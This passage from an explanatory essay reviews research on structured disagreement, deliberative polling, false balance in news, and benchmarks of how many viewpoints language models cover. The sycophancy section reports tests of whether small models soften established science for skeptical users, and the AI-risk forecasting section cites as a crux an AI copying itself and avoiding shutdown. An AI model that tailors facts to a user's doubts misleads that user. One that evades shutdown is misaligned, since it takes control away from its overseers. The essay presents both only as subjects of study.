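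They do suggest experiments that would avoid the problem. Researchers could recruit people who had never heard of Kialo and vary which arguments were already on the page. Or they could ask people to fill in both sides of a debate, to see how well they know their opponents' reasons. The second experiment would be a good test of whether the format helps people understand each other.

### A bot that supplies missing arguments

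Participants don't have to learn new software if a language model adds structure to an ordinary conversation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports preregistered tests of this approach, using ArgumentBot, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had already compiled a list of arguments by asking 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about the question.

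A language model compared the conversation with the list after two, five and eight minutes and picked a missing argument at random. The bot posted the argument, beginning with "Have you considered", and added a short explanation. It never asked anyone to respond. The bot appeared as a moderator in some groups and as an ordinary participant named Alex in others. In the second experiment, some groups also saw a label identifying it as AI. Control groups had no bot.

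The bot broadened the discussions a little. In the first experiment, groups with the bot covered 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in the control groups. In the second, groups with the bot covered between 16.2 and 17.4, compared with 15.4 in the control groups. The bot worked best as a moderator, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.23 on the number of arguments each person raised. As an ordinary participant, it had an effect of 0.16 in the first experiment and none in the second. The AI label made no reliable difference.

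These gains are smaller than the three arguments the bot supplied to each group. Vuk and colleagues counted an argument if a participant either introduced it or responded to it, so the increase may come mostly from people replying to the bot, though they were still taking up points their group had missed. The researchers chose a topic on which people were open to unfamiliar arguments, which probably helped. On a more divisive topic, such as a border wall, supporters and opponents might have ignored the bot.

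The researchers also expected the bot to encourage quieter people to speak, but report that it did not. They divided each person's number of comments by the average for their group, and found almost identical results with and without the bot. But these ratios average 1 in any group, whether everyone writes equally or one person writes nearly everything, so comparing the averages could hardly have revealed a change. They needed to compare how unevenly comments were distributed within each group.

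Participants in groups with the bot reported encountering more new arguments, but they didn't find the discussion more open to a wide range of viewpoints. In the second experiment, they felt that opportunities to contribute were less balanced. They also rated the discussion as less representative in three of the four versions, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. They may have resented the interruptions, or seeing three overlooked arguments in ten minutes may have made them realize how much their group was leaving out. If the second explanation is right, the lower rating was more accurate.

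### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polling is a much more ambitious way to have people weigh both sides. It shows what a representative group would think about an issue after considering it carefully. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

1. Pollsters draw a random sample of the public and ask for their views before giving them any information.
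2. Organizers prepare a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups. Moderators bring up arguments from both sides and keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
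5. Participants answer the original questions again, in private.

Nobody asks the participants to vote or reach a consensus, so they have little reason to conform. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters served as the control group. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that most Democrats with an opinion were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the most extreme answer.

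The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The table shows average support for five of them on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
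| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The parties rarely met in the middle. Both became less favorable to the minimum wage proposal, but Democrats changed their minds more. Some worried that a single national figure would ignore local differences. Both parties became more welcoming to refugees, with Republicans shifting more. The Green New Deal was one of the few proposals on which the parties moved further apart, though not significantly. Deliberation also had less effect where the parties had started closer together. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

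Feelings about the other party also improved. On a feeling thermometer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Ratings rose most among people who had started with the most extreme views. These effects are large compared with any in the reading experiments, although both parties still rated each other well below 50.

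According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views but remained more likely to take part in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues also note that some effects faded, though differences in voting intentions were still visible more than a year later.

### Why the briefing can't take the credit

The briefing at America in One Room was a structured disagreement, but the participants also had trained moderators, panels of experts, fact-checkers and three days with people they would not normally meet. The control group had none of these, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the briefing's format from the effect of everything else.

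Fishkin and colleagues think the briefing alone would have achieved little. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues also argue that information without discussion can make partisans hold their views more firmly, but Guess and Coppock found little sign of this in their experiments.

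Personal contact probably explains much of the new warmth. Psychologists have found that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice most reliably when the groups meet as equals and cooperate on a common goal with the support of an institution. The weekend met all these conditions. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, told Stanford News (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings". He and his colleagues observed that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room. No undocumented immigrants took part, because the sample included only registered voters, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Readers of a written briefing can learn how many people a deportation policy would affect, but they don't meet those people's relatives or friends.

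To separate these influences, researchers could mail the same briefing to a third group that stayed at home. If that group's views also converged, a chatbot that gave a balanced account might have a similar effect. Without such a group, America in One Room is strong evidence for bringing people together under good conditions but only weak evidence for giving them something balanced to read.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

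The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization that studies how people predict events, ran the closest thing to a formal test of the double crux procedure. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

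Eleven participants were skeptics. Nine of these were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk and included AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of this group. For eight weeks in 2023, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

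Skeptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent during the study, while concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Events outside the study contributed to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had begun taking AI risk more seriously.

The project largely succeeded in helping the two groups understand each other, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was similar to the list that side gave itself. The concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the skeptics knew that the concerned participants doubted anyone could reliably control a very capable AI.

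### Scoring a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and scored them in two ways. The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. The calculation uses a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero when someone is sure and highest at 50 percent:

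H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The value of information is Alice's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)]

This is about 2 percent of her current uncertainty. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes, though it may seem low for a question that could raise her forecast by 8 points.

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer together two people would expect to be once they knew the answer to a question. The score is negative if the answer would drive them further apart.

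These scores are stricter than Sabien's definition of a crux because they account for how likely each answer is. For example, if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. That question could be a good crux in an ordinary conversation. But skeptics saw only about a 0.2 percent chance of such events, so they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out the answer.

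### What the cruxes explained

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether independent evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. They didn't ask how people would respond to several answers at once, so a combination of cruxes might explain more of the disagreement.

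The groups also had different cruxes. If most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI safe agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of the risk from 25 to 2 percent, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1 percent. On this question, the two groups didn't share the if-then statements that a successful double crux requires. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and AI safety researchers for the concerned participants. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. For instance, the median person in each group would learn nothing from whether the U.S. economy grew by an average of 4 percent a year.

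The skeptics' low forecasts limited how much any crux could have moved them. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the seven decades after it. The method might be better suited to a dispute with a nearer deadline and less extreme forecasts, such as how many jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate.

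The study had no comparison group that debated AI risk without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether the search helped or hindered agreement. Other adversarial collaborations seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them, and about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. But those scientists could often run new experiments together, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do.

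The search did help to locate the disagreement, which was mostly about timing. When the researchers asked about a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median forecast was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected it by 2450. The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

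Some participants' views on what governments should do may not have depended on the forecasts they had spent eight weeks debating. One skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high.

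## False balance in news coverage and in model answers

The organizers of most of those trials chose questions on which informed people disagree. When the evidence clearly favors one side, an account that gives both sides equal room can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In 1995, for example, the *Washington Post* quoted Piers Corbyn, a London weather forecaster, who expected people to remember the theory of man-made warming as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". The newspaper reported his opinion accurately, but a reader who saw it next to the opposite opinion couldn't tell how many scientists agreed with him, and might easily have guessed about half.

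### Climate change in the newspapers

That article is one of the examples in the best-known study of false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, took a random sample of 636 news stories on global warming from four leading American newspapers, printed between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans contribute to warming:

- 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explain everything.
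- 35 percent presented both views but emphasized human causes.
- 6 percent emphasized doubts about human causes.
- 6 percent presented only human causes.

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the 35 percent came closest to the state of the science. They therefore objected to how much weight reporters gave the skeptics, not to reporters quoting them at all.

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasized the human causes of climate change. Equal treatment of both sides became common from 1990, although scientists were growing more confident that humans were responsible. The difference was that a small group of skeptics had become active and well known. Reporters often lack the time or training to check scientific claims, and quoting both sides is an easy substitute. But if they always quote the other side, anyone who can supply one, including lobbyists, can change the coverage. An industry plan leaked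 in 1998 called for spending $600,000 on media relations and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

Equal treatment has since become much rarer. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, cite a follow-up study in which its share of American newspaper articles fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3 percent in 2006. Their own study covered 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in Germany, India, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Journalists still quoted people who rejected the consensus, but usually dismissed their claims in the same article.

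*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covers 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that took some view of the causes of climate change, 90 percent reflected the scientific consensus, 6 percent were falsely balanced and 4 percent denied or played down the human role. Three conservative papers did significantly worse than the rest: Canada's *National Post*, Britain's *Daily Mail* and Australia's *Daily Telegraph*. The fall from 53 to 6 percent is too large to dismiss, but it is not an exact comparison because the sample included letters and opinion pieces, which Boykoff and Boykoff had left out. McAllister and colleagues point out that researchers keep citing the 2004 figures as though they described current coverage.

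A count of balanced articles can also miss imbalance in what newspapers choose to cover. McAllister and colleagues cite a study of three American newspapers, which found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. None of these studies measured what readers concluded, which would require an experiment.

### What readers conclude from opposing views

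In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) ran an experiment on news coverage of the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that gave claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read the article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

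According to The Open University's *MMR and the media*, British research on coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine found that attempts at balance gave the misleading impression that both sides had equal evidence.

Dixon and Clarke's readers weren't being foolish. An article that quotes two sides and says nothing about their size gives people some reason to think that experts are split. The natural remedy is to tell readers the size of each side, and *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tests whether that is enough. Koehler used four statements on which a panel of leading American economists had voted:

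| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| With a higher federal minimum wage, low-skilled workers would have noticeably more trouble finding jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

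Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with its exact percentages. Some also saw two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and the instructions explained how Koehler had chosen them. For the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who saw the comments perceived much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference.

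The dissenting comments didn't have to be strong. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

The distortion was clearest when Koehler asked for a general impression of how much the economists agreed. When he asked how many of 20 additional economists would agree with the statement, the comments did not reliably distort the answers. People could apparently still use the percentages when asked for a number, but readers of a news story are more likely to come away with an impression than a number.

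Koehler found the same pattern with film reviews. Everyone saw how many critics had liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each of ten films. Some people also saw an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, which made them slightly worse at telling widely praised films from those that divided critics. The effect sizes were 0.29 and 0.35 in two experiments. In a third experiment, Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt before judging the film, and the effect rose to 0.59. News stories also draw attention to their quotations, so opposing quotes may have a larger effect in news coverage than in the first two experiments, where people could skim the excerpts.

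Koehler suggests several possible explanations without testing which is right. People may give too much weight to a comment chosen because it disagreed with the majority. Or seeing two comments may make them picture two camps, which pulls their estimates toward an even split.

### Ninety-seven experts against three

Suppose a reporter asks 100 climate scientists whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming. Ninety-seven say yes and three say no. The reporter writes:

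> Dr. Adams says that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. Dr. Baker says that natural cycles can explain it.

Both sentences are accurate, but readers can't learn from them how the scientists split, because a reporter who always looks for one scientist from each side would have written the same two sentences if the split had been 50 to 50 or 3 to 97. If the reporter had picked two of the 100 scientists at random, they would have disagreed only about 6 percent of the time, because 97 × 3 = 291 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain one scientist from each side.

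Now add a weight-of-evidence statement:

> Of 100 climate scientists who answered the question, 97 agree with Dr. Adams and three agree with Dr. Baker.

A reader now has the missing information, although Koehler's results suggest that some readers will still imagine more disagreement than there is. The reader also doesn't know *why* so few scientists agree with Baker. One more sentence could help with that:

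> Dr. Baker thinks the sun is responsible, but satellite measurements, which began in the late 1970s, show no upward trend in its output.

In an argument map, the last sentence would be an objection to Baker's claim. The count is evidence about the experts rather than the climate, so a mapmaker would need to put it beside the map.

### How much a weight-of-evidence statement repairs

Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result than Koehler. In their three experiments on climate change, reported in *When fairness is flawed*, reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But people who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus did not lower their estimates. Some of their estimates rose, as did their own belief in climate change.

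The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose readers start out thinking that 75 percent of climate scientists agree, and two opposing quotations lower their guess to 65. A weight-of-evidence statement then raises it to 85, but would have raised it to 90 if readers hadn't seen the quotations. Their final guess is 10 points higher than where they started, but 5 points lower than it would have been with the statement alone. Koehler made the second comparison, since all his participants saw the percentages.

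The wording matters too. Koehler cites research in which a vague statement, such as that an expert was one of the few who disagreed, did not completely remove the effect. In another study he cites, numbers worked better when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

Television producers could show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, using three preregistered experiments with 887 people, nearly all of them students at German universities. Participants watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease, with either three supporters and three opponents of the vaccine or five supporters and one opponent. The discussion made people less willing to get vaccinated,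 and outnumbering the opponent did not reliably reduce this effect. In the two experiments that tested recall, at least 80 percent of viewers correctly remembered the number of supporters, so most had noticed the imbalance.

The discussion did somewhat less damage to viewers' intentions and their confidence in the vaccine when they had first read a warning that explained how false balance works. Answering the opponent's claims helped more, and on every outcome it explained at least twice as much of the variation in people's responses as the warning did. So a writer who simply gives the stronger side more space may achieve little, and would do better to answer the weaker side's arguments.

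Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to test the worry that people who distrust scientists will resent consensus statements and move further from the consensus. They found no evidence that the messages backfire, though some conservatives may feel pressured by them.

### Language models and users who doubt the science

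A chatbot could produce false balance because it talks to one person and can adjust its answer to suit them, which newspapers mostly can't do. AI researchers call the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear *sycophancy*. A sycophantic model that usually states the consensus on vaccines might describe "two sides" after a user expresses doubt.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three small models that anyone can download. The questions concerned climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and in others the user repeated a common myth that the model ought to correct. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's comment on it, from none to concern, mild doubt and strong doubt. The models gave 135,000 answers in all.

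None of the models shifted toward false balance when a user expressed doubt in a single message. When the user was strongly skeptical, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's scale. Qwen became somewhat more assertive while softening its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Messages that expressed concern but not doubt had almost no effect on any of the models.

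These results depend heavily on one of three measures. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus, but nearly all the answers scored near the best possible, so these scores could not show small changes. Cheon therefore relied mainly on counts of assertions of the consensus, hedges, and phrases that suggest two comparable sides. Such counts can detect small changes, but a model can use more assertive words without giving a better answer. It could also create false balance without any of the listed phrases, for example by giving a myth three well-written paragraphs.

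As a check, Cheon had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question, one given to a neutral user and the other to a strongly skeptical one. The judge rated the answer to the skeptic more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs. Chance would give 50 percent, so Llama did tend to answer skeptics more assertively, though far from always.

Longer conversations gave a less reassuring picture. Cheon put the models through five rounds of increasing skepticism about climate change, ending with talk of a conspiracy:

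| Model | Change in assertiveness from the first round to the fifth |
|---|---|
| Llama, overall | −0.09 |
| Llama, on established facts | −0.38 |
| Llama, when correcting myths | +0.50 |
| Qwen, overall | −0.22 |
| Mistral, overall | +0.17 |

As the conversation went on, Llama corrected the user's myths more firmly but became less firm about the facts themselves. Its overall score didn't show these opposite changes. On vaccines, even a single skeptical message slightly weakened its corrections of myths. The longer conversations used only a few questions, so Cheon treats them as a sign that single-message tests miss something rather than a precise measurement.

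Cheon could also tell from the models' internal activity whether a user was neutral or strongly skeptical, with 100 percent accuracy for Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. This is plausible and would explain why Mistral eventually reacted to repeated pressure. However, an attempt to show that this internal activity *caused* Llama's behavior was inconclusive.

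The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the ones behind today's leading chatbots, so the results may not apply to those chatbots. All three subjects were scientific, so the study did not cover settled questions of history, such as whether the Holocaust happened. It also tested only one cause of false balance. A company that wants structured disagreements might train or instruct its model to set out the main positions on any disputed topic, and that model could give vaccine myths as much weight as the evidence, even for a user who had expressed no doubt.

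### Presenting an open dispute as settled

The opposite error is false consensus, presenting an open dispute as settled. One of the economists on Koehler's panel made this error in a comment on the minimum wage: "The empirical evidence now pretty decisively shows no employment effect". But 38 percent of the panel had accepted the claim that an increase in the minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find, and 36 percent had rejected it. A reader who saw only this comment would get a worse picture of expert opinion than one who also saw an opposing comment.

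Boykoff and Boykoff came close to recommending false consensus. In addition to coverage of the causes of warming, they examined 367 articles on what to do about it, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias because they thought scientists generally agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Part of their evidence for this agreement was a treaty that 160 countries signed in 1992, which shows what governments decided rather than what scientists found.

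Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts Boykoff and Boykoff's finding about the causes of warming but objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is a good one, because climate scientists can estimate how much damage a given amount of warming will cause, but their expertise doesn't determine how much today's drivers should pay to prevent it. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who called balance a "fundamental check on biased reporting" when an issue is political and a problem only when the issue is scientific. In their defense, some of the dispute over mandatory action was factual, such as whether voluntary programs would reduce emissions by much.

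False balance and false consensus can also occur together. Brüggemann and Engesser complain that journalists focus so much on the conflict between people who warn about climate change and people who deny it that they overlook more relevant debates. Readers then overestimate how much the science is disputed and miss real disagreements among people who accept it.

### Why curing one error can cause the other

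Any single threshold for reporting a conclusion as fact involves a tradeoff between presenting broad agreement as an even dispute and presenting a real dispute as settled. Suppose a newspaper tells its reporters to state a conclusion as fact if at least 90 percent of experts accept it, and to quote both sides otherwise. They would state the conclusion about the carbon tax as fact, since 93 percent of the economists accepted it. On taxi fares, they would include one quotation from each side, although 86 percent of the economists agreed and only 4 percent disagreed. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent would fix this, but reporters would then also state a conclusion as fact when experts had split 62 to 38.

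Warnings have the same problem. The warning that Schmid and colleagues used explained false balance in general, without saying whether the discussion that followed was an example of it. That makes the warning easy to reuse, but they tested it only on a discussion in which one side was wrong. Before a debate on the minimum wage, it might lead viewers to dismiss a respectable position as a fringe one. Training a model to stand firm could also go too far. Llama became more assertive because a user doubted it, even though it had no new evidence. This did little harm on climate change, but the same behavior could produce false consensus on an open question. Cheon left questions of value out of the main results, so they don't show whether this happens.

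A weight-of-evidence statement avoids the threshold, because it can report 93 to 2 as easily as 38 to 36. But it requires a trustworthy count, and most questions have no panel of experts who vote on them. Counts can also mislead. *The Illusion of Consensus* describes four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it came from one original source as when they came from independent sources. If 97 experts all rely on one study, a writer should say so, because readers are unlikely to ask.

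In September 2025, the U.S. president warned pregnant women against taking paracetamol (Tylenol) because of a supposed link with autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticizes news reports that presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. But a reporter who declared every question about the drug settled would also have misled readers, since the review describes some clinical uncertainty about its use in pregnancy.

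### Splitting mixed questions

Much of this conflict comes from trying to give one kind of answer to a question with several parts. Brüggemann and Engesser summarize the climate consensus in four statements: the rise in temperatures is extraordinary, humans are its main cause, it creates problems for people and ecosystems, and emissions need to fall to avoid future damage. The first two are factual. The last depends on facts, but the word "need" also assumes that avoiding the damage is worth the cost, an assumption that most people may accept but that doesn't follow from the temperature record.

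If someone asks a chatbot whether the government should force companies to cut their emissions, it can divide the question like this:

| Part of the question | Kind of question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is human activity the main cause of recent warming? | Settled fact | A verdict, with the main evidence |
| How much more would mandatory limits achieve than voluntary programs, and at what cost? | Open fact | A range, saying which estimates have the best support |
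| How much should people give up now to protect people who will live later? | Value | The main positions and the reasons for each |

The answer can then explain how these parts relate to the original question. For example, someone who accepts the science could still oppose mandatory limits because they expect the costs to fall on poor families, or because they think a carbon tax would achieve the same result for less money.

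Splitting a question also makes some apparent disagreements easier to understand. The economist who dissented on taxi fares thought higher prices at busy times were probably good policy, but objected that "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" An answer that separated the effect on taxi supply from the question of who should bear the cost could have shown agreement on the first and real disagreement on the second.

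Positions that rest on a false claim are hard to present fairly. Some people oppose emission limits because they believe the warming is natural. Repeating this reason without comment creates false balance, but leaving these people out misrepresents who opposes the limits and why. An answer can mention the belief and say that it is wrong, then give the best case against limits that doesn't depend on it. If a position has no case without the false claim, as with a proposal to ban a vaccine *because* it causes autism, the question needs a verdict even though it contains the word "should". Hand's criterion leads to the same result, since no reasonable argument remains on the other side.

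## Benchmarks of how many viewpoints a model covers

An answer can get the facts right, keep them separate from value judgments and still leave out what many people think. AI researchers test for this by collecting the positions people hold on a question and measuring the fraction that a model's answer includes, which they call *coverage*. Suppose Americans hold four views on the minimum wage: raise it to $17, raise it by less, leave it to the states, or abolish it. An answer that describes only the first two has a coverage of 0.5.

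To calculate coverage, researchers must decide what counts as a separate view and when an answer includes it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases both decisions on the judgments of ordinary people.

### OvertonBench

Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on topics like gun control and tariffs, and the other 45 concern matters such as religion, family and work. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant got three of the questions, and for each one they:

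1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
3. voted on at least ten other participants' statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

Software then used a method adapted from Pol.is to group people who had voted alike, and treated each group as one viewpoint. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved, on average, of 85 percent of statements from their own group and 49 percent from other groups.

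An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, a model M has:

Coverage(M, x) = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that M's answer covers) ÷ (number of viewpoints in W(x))

The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all n questions:

OvertonScore(M) = [Coverage(M, x₁) + … + Coverage(M, xₙ)] ÷ n

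For example, participants held six views on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Suppose an answer covers only two: support for stricter gun laws, held by about 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position that accepts some regulation but affirms gun rights, held by about 5 percent. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, which counts each view in proportion to its popularity. The answer's weighted score is about 0.66.

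Coverage and weighted coverage can differ greatly because some viewpoints have very few holders. About 60 people answered each question, and the software sorted their opinions on firing government workers into 19 groups. On whether Russia is an ally, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, so its coverage was 0.5. Only 7 percent of participants held those four viewpoints, or about one person each, so its weighted coverage was 0.07.

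### What the scores mean

The eight models had OvertonScores of 0.35 to 0.41 out of a possible 1. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would average 0.169. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.69, so for almost a third of the viewpoints, no model's answer was rated highly enough to count as covering them.

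The ranking of the models depended on the subject:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

DeepSeek V3 ranked last of the eight models on political questions and first on the others, so a single OvertonScore is weak evidence of how a model will handle a particular topic.

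A model can get a low score without leaving views out. On gun control, o4-mini was scored as covering two of the six viewpoints, and the other seven models as covering none. It's unlikely that all seven answers left out both public safety and gun rights. More likely, people rated how well the whole answer represented *their* perspective. A gun owner who reads two good paragraphs on the Second Amendment and two on the case for regulation might reasonably give the answer a 3. If everyone did the same, a structured disagreement that described all six views fairly would score zero.

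The weighted scores fit this explanation. A model could score 0.524, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3 (0.530), by giving a verdict on each question that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that scores are also low because people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them. When they tried cutoffs between 3.6 and 4, the same three models stayed on top, but none of these cutoffs would count a viewpoint as covered if its holders all chose 3.

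Poole-Dayan and colleagues then compared coverage with perceived neutrality, using earlier ratings of how politically slanted people found models' answers. Among the seven models in both datasets, those with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (r = −0.41), possibly because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral but represent few people. However, seven models are too few to establish a trend, and this one depends on o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the strongest perceived slant. Without it, the correlation is about +0.08. The safer conclusion is that the two measures differ, so a company can't substitute one for the other.

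All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored three later models on the political questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated them. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, lower than any of the original eight. These models have also been replaced, but their scores are no evidence that coverage rises automatically as models improve.

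The predicted scores are also less reliable than they may seem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between automated and human results, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven models in each ranking kept their human scores. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh.

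### Positions nobody holds

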